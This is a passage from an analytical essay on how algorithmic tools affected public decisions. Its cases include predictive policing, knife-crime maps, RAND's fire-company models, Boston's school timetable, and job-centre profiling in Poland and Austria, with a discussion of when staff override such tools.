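This evidence is weaker than the word "randomized" in the paper's title suggests, because the researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they were not answering calls, so on a busy night they would have had less time for patrol, and there would probably have been more crime. Less patrol would then appear to be linked to more crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. The difference between the software's estimated effect and the analysts' could also easily be due to chance, judging by the paper's margins of error.

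In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes on 62 days when officers used the software's map and 347 on 62 days when they used the analyst's. If the software's estimated advantage was real, it would have prevented only about 20 more crimes over that period, and ordinary variation could easily hide a difference of that size.

The developers later used the same trials to check for racial bias in arrests. Officers made more arrests in the software's squares than in the analysts', but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. The racial makeup of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the software's map and days when they used the analysts'. These results suggest that switching from analysts to software did not make arrests more racially biased, but they do not show that either method was fair. Both relied on records from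 the same police department, and comparing them would not reveal a bias they shared.

### How officers used the forecasts

Officers in Los Angeles varied greatly in how far they followed the maps. During the trial in the Southwest division, some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the marked squares and others less than 1,000. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who observed the department for several years, found that many officers thought they learned nothing new from the forecasts. This complaint has some basis, because the list changed little from day to day. Some officers also saw the technology as a way for managers to monitor them.

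But officers were badly placed to judge how accurate the forecasts were. In the Southwest accuracy test, the software marked about 4,700 squares over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened inside them, or about one for every 100 squares. The analyst's squares had about one crime for every 230. The software was twice as accurate, but an officer visiting a few squares a shift would have found nothing on almost every visit with either map. She lacked the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein set as a condition, so she could not learn from her visits which map to trust.

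The same arithmetic helps explain the software's low success rate in Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 reporters from The Markup compared 23,631 predictions that the software had made for the city's police in 2018 with the crimes reported there. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the right type at the right time and place. The developers' much better results measured the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted squares, while the reporters measured the share of squares that had a crime. By the reporters' measure, the software in Los Angeles was right only about 1 percent of the time. The reporters did not compare the software with an analyst or a simple count, so their results cannot show whether the Plainfield police would have chosen better without it. A captain told them that the police had hardly used the software.

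In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND found no decline in crime after police adopted a similar tool, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. RAND suggested several possible explanations, including that the trial was too small to detect a modest effect and that districts did not carry out the plan consistently. Even an accurate forecast may not reduce crime if commanders cannot spare the officers or do not know what to do at the location.

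Dutch police gave intelligence officers the job of interpreting the forecasts. The police's Crime Anticipation System, introduced nationwide in 2017, uses an algorithm that learns from past records to predict where crimes will occur. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a study that followed its introduction for 31 months. Police managers wanted to know why the system had picked a place, but the intelligence officers could not find out from the algorithm. At first the officers just passed the predictions on. Later they looked for their own explanations, then began to select which predictions managers would see, and eventually replaced predictions with their own judgement.

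This brought the knowledge of intelligence staff back into the decision, though not necessarily that of officers on the street. It also made the system almost impossible to evaluate, because a manager who believed he was following an algorithm might be following a colleague's opinion. If crime then fell, nobody could tell which had helped. If the intelligence officers had recorded each replacement and the reason for it, the police could have compared their choices with the algorithm's.

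By then American cities were abandoning PredPol. Los Angeles stopped using it in the spring of 2020, and that June Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021.

### Crime maps in Britain

Britain is moving in the other direction. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024) describes a forecast that West Midlands Police has used since April 2024. The force's data analysts built the model with help from Project Guardian, the force's specialist team on youth violence. It uses past records of knife crime and of crime in general to predict where people under 25 will commit knife crimes over the next four weeks.

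Only members of that team can see the forecasts. They read them alongside intelligence reports when they plan patrols, and their analysts also review every knife offence that causes injury. As in the Netherlands, people who know about particular offenders and disputes therefore see the forecast before it reaches a patrol officer, but West Midlands Police planned this arrangement. The force says the model is 38 percent more accurate on average than a traditional hotspot map. That figure measures only predictive accuracy, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, still lists the practice as "untested".

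In April 2026 the UK government published a plan to halve knife crime within a decade, based partly on a map that divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons. Each hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, more than four times the area of a PredPol square. The current map shows where police have recorded knife crime but does not forecast it. The government stresses that a year's recorded knife crime fell within less than 2.5 percent of the hexagons.

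That figure makes knife crime look more concentrated than it is. Police in England and Wales record roughly 50,000 knife offences a year, so even if each had happened in a different hexagon, they would have filled only about 3.4 percent of the map. Still, parts of central London had 45 or more offences in a single hexagon.

In the plan's example from Brixton, in south London, the map highlighted two hexagons with a lot of knife crime. Police and council staff then worked out that the main cause was mobile phone robbery, and identified the streets and junctions involved, the people behind much of it and the places where they hid knives. With this information, the council and police could improve the cameras, redesign the hiding places and send youth workers to the people most at risk. A patrol sent to the middle of a hexagon would not have known these details. The plan gives no figures for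 crime in Brixton afterwards, so the example illustrates the method well but is not yet evidence that it reduces crime.

The government now requires something similar elsewhere. It has set aside about £26 million for 27 police forces. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* reports that, to get the money, a force must write a problem-solving plan for each small area. This gives local staff a reason to find out why a place is dangerous. Each plan should aim to cut knife crime by at least 33 percent over two years. An area chosen after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway, so the government will need to compare these areas with similar ones that got no money.

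*AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, a UK government press release from August 2025, announces a more ambitious map, due by 2030. It would predict crime in real time using data from police, councils and social services, possibly including the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Council and social services records could fill some gaps in police data, such as trouble on an estate that residents report to their landlord but not to the police. They would also bring in the problems of caseworkers' records, and a social worker's note about a family could affect how often police patrol the family's street.

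Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) says that communities will help to shape pilot projects based on the map. Residents could improve these projects if they can point out places where people do not report crime. The civil liberties group Liberty wants firmer guarantees. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent tests before police use any AI system on the public, and for a right to know about and challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

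The feedback loop could also return, depending on which offences the map counts. Victims report many stabbings and robberies, but police usually discover carried knives by searching people. The government wants forces to use more of their stop and search powers in knife-crime hotspots, and Black people are already 3.8 times as likely as white people to be searched. If the knives found in those searches count towards the next map, the hexagons where officers search most will tend to look the most dangerous.

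## Urban planning: fire stations, school timetables and planning applications

A neighbourhood that loses its fire station may go without one for decades, whereas a police force can correct a bad crime forecast in next month's list. American cities have used computer models for such decisions since the 1960s. New York used formulas fitted to measured journeys to help choose which fire companies to close. Boston set school start times with an optimiser, a program that searches for the arrangement that best meets stated aims. Both projects were more modest than the redesigned cities that Scott criticised as high modernism, but people who knew the places involved objected to both.

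### The square-root law

In January 1968 the New York fire department began working with the New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation, which had started out in military analysis. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) reports that fire alarms had risen from 116,000 a year to 227,000 in five years, while firefighting resources had barely changed. Kolesar was one of the institute's researchers, so the paper is an insider's account.

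The researchers first built a detailed simulation of the department's work. But senior officers mostly wanted to know how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them, a company being a crew with its engine or ladder truck. For this, a much simpler formula turned out to be more useful. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked it against theory, simulated data and real measurements:

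average response distance ≈ k√(A/N)

Here A is the area of a district, N is the number of engines free to respond, and k is a constant that depends on factors such as the street layout. Each free engine covers an area of A/N on average, and the distance across an area grows with its square root. A city therefore needs four times as many free engines to halve the average distance.

*A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* estimates N, the number of free engines, as n − λES, where n is the number stationed in the district, λ is the alarm rate and ES is the total engine time each alarm takes. If a district has 12 alarms an hour and each occupies one engine for half an hour, six engines are out on average.

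Suppose a district covers 16 square miles, k is 0.6, and the city cuts the number of engines from 16 to 12.

| Engines out on calls | Average distance with 16 engines (miles) | Average distance with 12 engines (miles) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Six | 0.76 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Eight | 0.85 | 1.20 | 41% |

The same four closures do far more harm where crews are busy. The last row is realistic for the Bronx of the time, where, according to a RAND report, about half the fire companies were typically unavailable at eight o'clock on a summer evening. An engine travelling at 20 miles an hour takes about a minute to cover the extra distance in that row.

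### What fire crews knew

Crews knew how overworked they were. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year. The researchers rode to fires, slept in firehouses and sat beside the dispatchers, and their formula included workload, measured by the number of engines already out.

In 1967 New York's fire department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve the older company's workload. A year later Engine 82 was still the busiest in the city and Engine 85 was second. Alarms were rising everywhere, but the simulation revealed another cause, which crews could not easily have worked out from their own calls. Dispatchers had to send three engines to every alarm if three were free, so they often sent the new engine as an unneeded second or third engine to rubbish fires and false alarms. The department later adopted "adaptive response", which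 *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes as sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably less serious.

The two sides disagree about how much traffic affected fire engines' speed. Green and Kolesar write that nobody in the department knew how fast the engines travelled. The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who are fierce critics of the project, reply that the department had already timed several units and found that their speed varied with the hour, the season and road accidents. RAND ran its own field experiment, during which firefighters threw some of the stopwatches against the firehouse walls. *Determining the Relation Between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) reports that traffic and the time of day had only minor effects on average speeds.

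According to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), the researchers timed 2,000 journeys by 15 units, none of them engines, with 11 in Lower Manhattan, four in Brooklyn and Queens, and none in the Bronx. The sample was plainly poor, but Green and Kolesar say that later tests in other cities confirmed the relation between distance and travel time. A driver who knows that one street is blocked every afternoon has useful local knowledge, but it would rarely change how many fire companies a borough needs.

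A more serious problem was that the models counted only the time until engines reached the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace estimate that crews needed another two to ten minutes to get water on a fire, and that it took longest in crowded tenements. Firefighters who had carried hoses up tenement stairs knew this. The models used response time as a proxy for deaths and damage, and the researchers understood the problem with doing so. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed the use of such internal measures in place of real outcomes. In about 1972 Ignall proposed comparing the distance engines had travelled with the damage each fire did, to find out how much difference a minute made.

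RAND published a study of this kind, *Fire Severity and Response Distance*, in 1977, using records of 115,000 building fires between 1968 and 1970. Those fires all happened before the city began closing fire companies on the basis of the models in November 1972, but the study appeared after most of the closures.

Some officers also had ideas about why there were so many fires. In 1970 Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, wrote that fire was "largely a social problem", made worse by bad housing and uncollected rubbish. He recommended that a senior fire officer join every city agency dealing with housing and redevelopment. He also thought recently added companies would absorb much of the expected rise in fires. The formula could show how far an engine would have to travel, but more alarm data would not have led planners to consider increasing rubbish collection.

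Joe Flood's book *The Fires* portrays the department's chief, John O'Hagan, as rejecting Kirby's advice. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe disputes this in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a long rebuttal in his defence. She points out that the department already worked with other agencies and opened three more companies in the Bronx in 1970, though her own list shows that two of the three closed in 1974.

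### How New York chose the closures

In November 1972 the city closed six of its roughly 375 fire companies and moved seven others. As the city's finances worsened, the mayor's office asked for more closures. In an affidavit quoted in *Towns v. Beame* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1974), O'Hagan, by then fire commissioner, described how the department chose eight companies.

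The department divided the city into 21 regions and classified them by seven types of fire hazard. It used a RAND model to find areas where response times were shorter than in similar areas. It chose which fire companies to close in those areas after calculating the effect on distance, time and workload, and checking that neighbouring companies could cover. O'Hagan said he had consulted borough commanders about which auxiliary and administrative services to cut, but he did not mention asking the crews about the companies.

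This procedure requires the city to choose between treating places equally and treating fires equally, and data cannot settle that choice. Suppose two districts have the same area and type of buildings, but one has eight times as many fires. If the city wants equal response distances, it needs the same number of free engines in each district. If it wants the shortest average distance per fire, it needs four times as many free engines in the busier district, because the best number grows with the two-thirds power of the number of fires. Green and Kolesar describe a later model, published in 1976, that let fire chiefs set the balance between these aims.

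The plaintiffs in *Towns v. Beame* said that minorities made up nearly all the residents of seven of the eight areas losing a company. The judge doubted the figure but accepted it for the sake of argument, and still allowed the closures. He found that the city had chosen the companies solely on the basis of neutral, scientific data. Green and Kolesar, who had no reason to play down the models, write that many other considerations, "some overtly political", also affected the closures of the 1970s.

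Experience carried little weight in court without statistics to support it. In the same court's *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), residents and firefighters tried to stop the first closures with evidence from Edward McAniff, a former chief with 29 years in the department. The judge remarked that they had little evidence on the planned changes, and that it came from McAniff and was "not statistically documented". McAniff's knowledge was also somewhat out of date, because he had retired in 1965, before the worst of the fires.

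### Whether the closures burned the Bronx

Wallace and Wallace argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires. Flood tells a similar story with more sympathy for those involved. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* summarises the story as one of hubris, in which O'Hagan used RAND's analysis to justify closures that pleased mayors short of money.

Wolfe replies that RAND supplied measuring tools and "was not in the room when the decisions were made". She argues that the budget forced the cuts and that the department protected its companies as well as it could, closing 7 percent of them while its workforce fell by 19 percent. It also gave 32 companies in poor neighbourhoods six firefighters instead of the usual five. Wallace and Wallace answer that most of the lost companies had served poor neighbourhoods, and that the city often reopened those it had closed in white or integrated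 middle-class areas.

The fire counts are inconclusive. By Wolfe's figures, building fires in the Bronx rose from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976, then fell to 10,054 in 1978, although most of the closed companies had not come back. But the borough lost nearly 303,000 residents during the decade, and fires may have fallen because there were fewer people and fewer buildings left to burn.

Insurance is a strong rival explanation. From 1968, many states set up schemes to insure inner-city buildings that private insurers refused to cover, and the schemes often paid out more than a building was worth. Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, compared neighbourhoods in 26 cities before and after the schemes began, in states with and without them. Neighbourhoods likely to have relied on the schemes lost an average of 313 older homes per census tract, about 30 percent of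 their 1950 housing. A recent history by Bench Ansfield, reviewed in The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, also blames landlords who burned their buildings for profit.

Much of the destruction would therefore probably have happened even with every fire company in place. However, a fire that a landlord starts for the insurance money can destroy more flats when the nearest free engine is farther away, and nobody has separated the effects of insurance and distance. New York closed companies because of its budget, and it relied heavily on the models to choose which ones.

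The department kept using the models after the people who understood them had left. When Green and Kolesar visited about 30 years later, it had recently used the station-siting model to support closing six firehouses. The program had originally given more weight to places with more fires, but that feature had since been lost. No one understood the old code well enough to restore it, so staff adjusted the results by hand.

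### Lee's case against large models

While New York was closing its first fire companies, the planner Douglass Lee was criticizing a more ambitious kind of model. His article "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973) examined simulations that tried to predict how a whole city would grow, including where people would live, work and travel. Lee concluded that these models had achieved none of their goals and had little prospect of doing better. They needed huge amounts of data, yet were too coarse for most decisions and so complicated that even their builders had trouble explaining a result. He advised planners to start from a particular problem and use the simplest model that would help.

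The fire project largely supports his view. Green and Kolesar say that the siting model was the team's simplest and also its most influential and enduring. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that people can challenge a model. Wallace and Wallace complain that officials presented the fire models as too complicated for citizens to understand, when the hardest mathematics in them was a square root. If the department had published the table of engines and distances for each district, a firefighter could have pointed out that the figure for engines out on calls was too low.

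Michael Wegener replied to Lee in 1994 with a survey of about a dozen urban models in use. He argued that better data and faster computers had overcome many of the technical problems. This is a fair answer to Lee's complaints about cost and computing power, but it helps less when nobody has collected the relevant facts or when residents want different things. Boston had both problems.

### Boston's school timetable

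Boston's school buses serve more than one school each morning. Two schools that each need ten buses will need twenty in total if they start at the same time, but ten may be enough if they start an hour apart. The cheapest timetable therefore spreads start times across the morning, which means some schools have to start early.

The city held a competition for a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Its members were Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). They first wrote a program to plan the bus routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the program cut the fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017, and the schools kept using it.

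The team then worked on start times. Its optimiser had to give every school one start time and leave each bus enough time to travel between schools. It searched for timetables that combined low transport costs with other aims, such as later starts for teenagers, who tend to fall asleep late. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, the criteria came from community feedback. The optimiser could find timetables on the "efficiency frontier", where no criterion can improve without another getting worse, but a person still had to choose among them.

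On 6 December 2017 the School Committee approved a new timetable for the following year, which changed the start times of 84 percent of the city's 125 public schools. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) lists the expected improvements:

| Share of pupils | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | Over 94% |
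| Elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |

The plan clearly succeeded on these measures. But the second measure counts any finish before four o'clock as an improvement, and some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15. With a school day of six and a half hours, their pupils would finish at 1:45. A parent who works until five would then need more than three hours of childcare, when she might have needed less than one hour under the old timetable.

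Parents knew when their shifts began, whether a grandparent could collect a child at lunchtime, and how they would get two children to schools with very different start times. The city had asked for views on start times in general, but families could not work out what a change would mean for them until the list of schools appeared. The local blogger adamg (2017) reported in *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* that an online petition soon had more than 5,300 signatures. The parent group QUEST records that one mother told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids". The group also collected a statement that the decision was "not racially equitable". Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes* reports that parents also protested at a Christmas-tree lighting.

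The superintendent withdrew the timetable before the Christmas holiday. In a letter published in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* (2017), the school system promised people more opportunity to share their "viewpoints, expertise, and experiences".

Listening to families could have solved only part of the problem. Suppose most parents at one school work early hospital shifts and would welcome a 7:15 start, while most parents at another could not manage it. If the optimiser gives the early start to the second school, swapping the schools' start times could leave both groups better off, and the city could have discovered this by asking. But if parents at both schools want 8:30 and there are only enough buses for one school at that time, their interests conflict, and the city has to disappoint one group however much it knows about both.

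Protest is a poor way to settle such conflicts, because people object more loudly to losing something than to never having had it. Under the old timetable, nearly three-quarters of secondary pupils started at eight o'clock or earlier. Withdrawing the plan left them with those early starts, at least for the time being, but their parents had less reason to protest. The MIT team later supplied data for a *Boston Globe* feature that let readers explore the trade-offs between timetables, which would have been more useful to parents before the vote.

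### Reading plans and objections in 2025 and 2026

Many newer tools for planning departments read documents and leave the decision to officials. In June 2025 the UK government announced Extract, which uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning maps and files into digital data. The government said the tool took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand, and planned to offer it to all English councils by spring 2026. Councils including Exeter and Hillingdon helped test it.

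A tool like this can preserve local knowledge, since in some offices one long-serving planner may be the only person who knows which drawer holds the map of protected trees. But if the tool misreads a boundary, it could place a protected tree outside its zone, and a newcomer would have no reason to doubt the digital map. The time saved does not show how often such errors occur, so a council would need to check a sample of the results against the paper originals.

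The government has also built Consult, which uses a language model to identify the main themes in responses to public consultations and sort the responses by theme. Its first real use was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which received more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked the sorting and sometimes disagreed with it, but the government reported that these disagreements made a negligible difference to the overall ranking of the themes.

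That is a sensible test for a national consultation, where ministers want to know which concerns are most common. It is less suitable for planning applications. An English council has to consider objections that raise relevant planning matters, and one well-founded objection can outweigh hundreds of others. Suppose 200 residents write about traffic, and one writes that the field floods every winter and that the developer surveyed it in August. A summary would rank flooding last and might leave out the month of the survey.

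Unlike most of what Boston's parents or the Bronx's firefighters knew, the resident's fact is in writing and reaches the right office. It can affect the decision only if a planning officer reads the letter. A council could test a sorting tool by adding a few letters with decisive facts about a site to a pile of ordinary objections and counting how many of those facts appear in the officer's report.

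## What happens to staff judgement after a tool arrives

Agencies often respond to worries about a tool by pointing out that staff can override it, but this protects local knowledge only if staff do so. In Poland's job centres, they hardly ever did. Most of the tools described so far left a person with some say, though Australia's home-care assessors lost the power to override theirs.

### Poland's three profiles

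From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a rules-based algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which nobody could appeal against. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I, supposedly the easiest to employ, had fewer options. Those in profile III could get almost nothing, because the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

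The software gave points for the answers to 24 questions, and the total determined a person's profile. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The labour ministry had set the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. The formula did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the actual shares were 2 percent in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III, the group that got almost no help.

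Counsellors could change a profile, and with such a crude formula they must often have had grounds to. But they changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, according to 2015 ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half of the counsellors had changed at least one. The average counsellor had 234 clients, so at that rate she would have changed one or two of their profiles. A later figure for corrections was still below 4 percent.

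Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly. Some worked around it instead, which the override rate does not capture. A low override rate could therefore reflect counsellors' reluctance to correct the algorithm as well as agreement with its results.

One question was why the person found it hard to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client whose only problem was having no address. If the client was dirty, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Another counsellor looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure a homeless client ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

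The counsellors' knowledge affected these results but did not always help the client, since profile III closed off most support. It also left misleading records, in which an analyst would later have found many people struggling with competition and none with homelessness. The American caseworkers who inflated foster children's CANS scores created the same problem.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified the personal data it used. The government withdrew the system the following year. The ruling did not settle whether counsellors would have sorted people better than the system did.

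### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a risk score for the same purpose. The score used regression on past records to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work, which placed them in a high, medium or low group. The medium group was to get the most support, but counsellors would still decide what each person received.

AMS (2019) described the score as a "second opinion" for counsellors to compare with their own impression of the client. It also said that the software did not account for motivation, so counsellors knew of at least one thing they could add. According to an official answer published by the Austrian Parliament, counsellors remained responsible for judging a person's chances.

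The performance targets gave counsellors less encouragement to correct the computer. According to training slides from AMS (2020), the targets used only the chances calculated by the computer. One target measured how well training worked for people in the medium group. If the computer put a woman in the low group, but her counsellor thought she belonged in the medium group and sent her on a course that led to a job, her success would not count towards that target, and the office would get no credit for the counsellor's correction. The rule may have had a sensible purpose, since an office could otherwise improve its figures by moving people who were likely to fail into the low group.

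Austria's data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, a few months before its planned nationwide launch, so there is no Austrian override rate from normal use to compare with Poland's. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court relied on counsellors' authority to override the recommendation using additional information.

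VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS won its case only after the ban had forced it to delete its data and development work, worth about €2.5 million. The head of the service said it would not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

### Why staff leave a result alone

The Polish counsellors had very little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors probably skipped some questions. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where a client might not want to mention an illness or a prison sentence. A counsellor in this position may accept the computer's result because she has learned nothing that would contradict it.

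A counsellor who disagreed with the profile had to type a justification, while accepting it required no explanation. The software also warned her that it recorded every change. Five minutes of writing would have doubled the length of an average case. A job centre could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a sentence of explanation for a random sample of accepted profiles.

Blame can have a similar effect. Suppose a counsellor thinks there is a probability p that changing a result would be right. She values a correct change at B, expects to lose L if the change turns out to be wrong, and has to put in effort C. If nobody blames her for accepting a wrong result, making the change is worth it to her only when

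p > (C + L) / (B + L)

The values below are invented, but they show how much an office's rules can matter.

| Office | B | L | C | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note, mistakes forgiven | 10 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Long justification, mistakes held against her | 10 | 20 | 4 | 80% |

A counsellor who is 60 percent sure the tool is wrong would change its result in the first office and leave it alone in the second. The second office therefore loses many corrections that would probably have been right. Staff in the first office will make some changes that are more likely wrong than right, so some penalty for careless overrides is reasonable. But an agency that records and questions only disagreement with the tool will usually set that penalty too high.

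Polish job centres also received extra money for good performance, which managers could pay out as bonuses. This encouraged staff to offer programme places to people who were likely to find work anyway. A counsellor could give a difficult case the right to apply by moving that person into profile II, but the office still had a financial reason to choose someone else.

Staff may also not know what the tool has already taken into account. The Polish software hid the points for each answer, and the ministry kept the formula secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, note that call screeners in Allegheny County were also told little about how their tool worked and made a collaborative game of finding out. Without this information, a counsellor who marks a client down for a long spell of unemployment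 may count it twice, and one who assumes the computer knows about an eviction may leave it out.

The Polish handbook described one situation in which counsellors could change a client's profile, when they sensed a mismatch between his attitude and his answers. This encouraged them to use their impressions to catch people gaming the questionnaire. It gave them less encouragement to act when they noticed that an honest client's real difficulty was missing from the form.

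### Automation bias

Psychologists instead attribute unused overrides to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the computer has not flagged it. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on such mental habits and neglected the policies, workplaces, professional norms and technology around the worker.

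Experiments give some support to that criticism. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a predicted performance score and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some were told that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, either in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. The results therefore give no sign that people are especially inclined to defer to computers.

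In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found another bias, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A worker with this bias may override a low score for a person she instinctively trusts and accept the same score for somebody else. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

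These results do not rule out automation bias in a job centre. The participants had no clients waiting and did not have to justify disagreeing with the tool. They also had not used the same tool every day for years, so the experiments could not detect a habit that develops slowly. But the results do suggest that agencies should check whether workload and paperwork explain a low override rate before attributing it to automation bias.

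Interviews with 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States also suggest that deference is less common than critics fear. Two of the three tools covered used AI, and the third raised flags by fixed rules. Nine practitioners described combining a tool's results with their own judgement, five described ignoring the results, and only one showed signs of deferring to them, with some practitioners fitting more than one description. Those who combined the two usually understood what data the tool used and accepted that their own judgement could be faulty.

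One American worker said she had decided to close a case, but a score of 20 made her look at it again. Another practitioner had stopped trusting the rules-based tool after it flagged a child as high risk and she learned, when she visited the school to discuss the case, that the child had died.

The numbers are small, and five of the 13 were not using their tool at the time, so they described what they expected to do. What people say in an interview can also differ from what they do. The Douglas County teams, whose meetings the researchers could check, mostly ignored the score. Combining a score with judgement also does not necessarily improve decisions. Seven of the nine who did so showed signs of bias. For example, several said they would be more cautious about a low-risk child if a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

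### When the law relies on the override

Governments often treat a worker's power to override a tool as the safeguard that makes it acceptable. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee algorithms. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with meaningful human review.

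Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably oversee tools in the way these policies require. If so, the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to a check that does not work, and then blame a junior official when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using the tool at all and to give evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could go ahead.

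In the Austrian ruling, the court accepted the tool because counsellors could override it. Counsellors in Poland had the same power, but according to the ministry's figures they used it on fewer than one profile in a hundred. A legal test based only on whether the power exists would treat an office where staff use it well the same as one where they never use it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is probably too sweeping for public agencies. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a fault had made wrong, and teams with a score in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial seem to have made better choices. But the Allegheny staff had files to check, and the Colorado teams had colleagues to argue with. This supports Green's proposal, because it would require an agency to show that its own staff worked under similar conditions.

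Overriding the tool more often would not always lead to better decisions. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses employment services to illustrate a theoretical problem. A counsellor who could predict perfectly who would find work might still choose the wrong people for training if she did not know the policy's purpose. She might pick whoever was most likely to get a job when the government wanted to raise the qualifications of a particular group. Counsellors in different districts could also make choices that were each reasonable but together defeated the policy. In the paper's tests on a standard dataset, changing a limited number of an algorithm's recommendations had a large effect on the overall results.

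A low override rate does not by itself show that something is wrong. To judge that, an agency needs to know whether the changes staff made were good ones and whether staff saw other errors and let them pass, and Poland's figures do not show either.

### Indiana's call centres

Staff can start using an override again if they still have the knowledge it requires. But AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, notes that automation often changes caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. Indiana changed caseworkers' jobs so much that they no longer knew their clients.

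In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, eventually worth about US$1.3 billion, to run the application process for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Governor Mitch Daniels had reason to want change, since the old system was slow and some caseworkers had taken part in fraud. The new system used call centres, online forms and software that assigned tasks to whoever was free, but it had no risk score.

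Virginia Eubanks describes the effects in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). Before the change, a family had a caseworker in a local office. Afterwards, about 1,500 state employees moved to a private contractor. Clients spoke to a different person each time they called, and sent their documents to a central processing site. If a document was lost or misfiled, the system could close the case for "failure to cooperate".

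Omega Young, a woman in Evansville with terminal cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital. She had called to explain, but she lost her benefits anyway. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. She had no caseworker who knew why she had missed the appointment and had the authority to keep her case open, although the reason was neither tacit nor hard to record.

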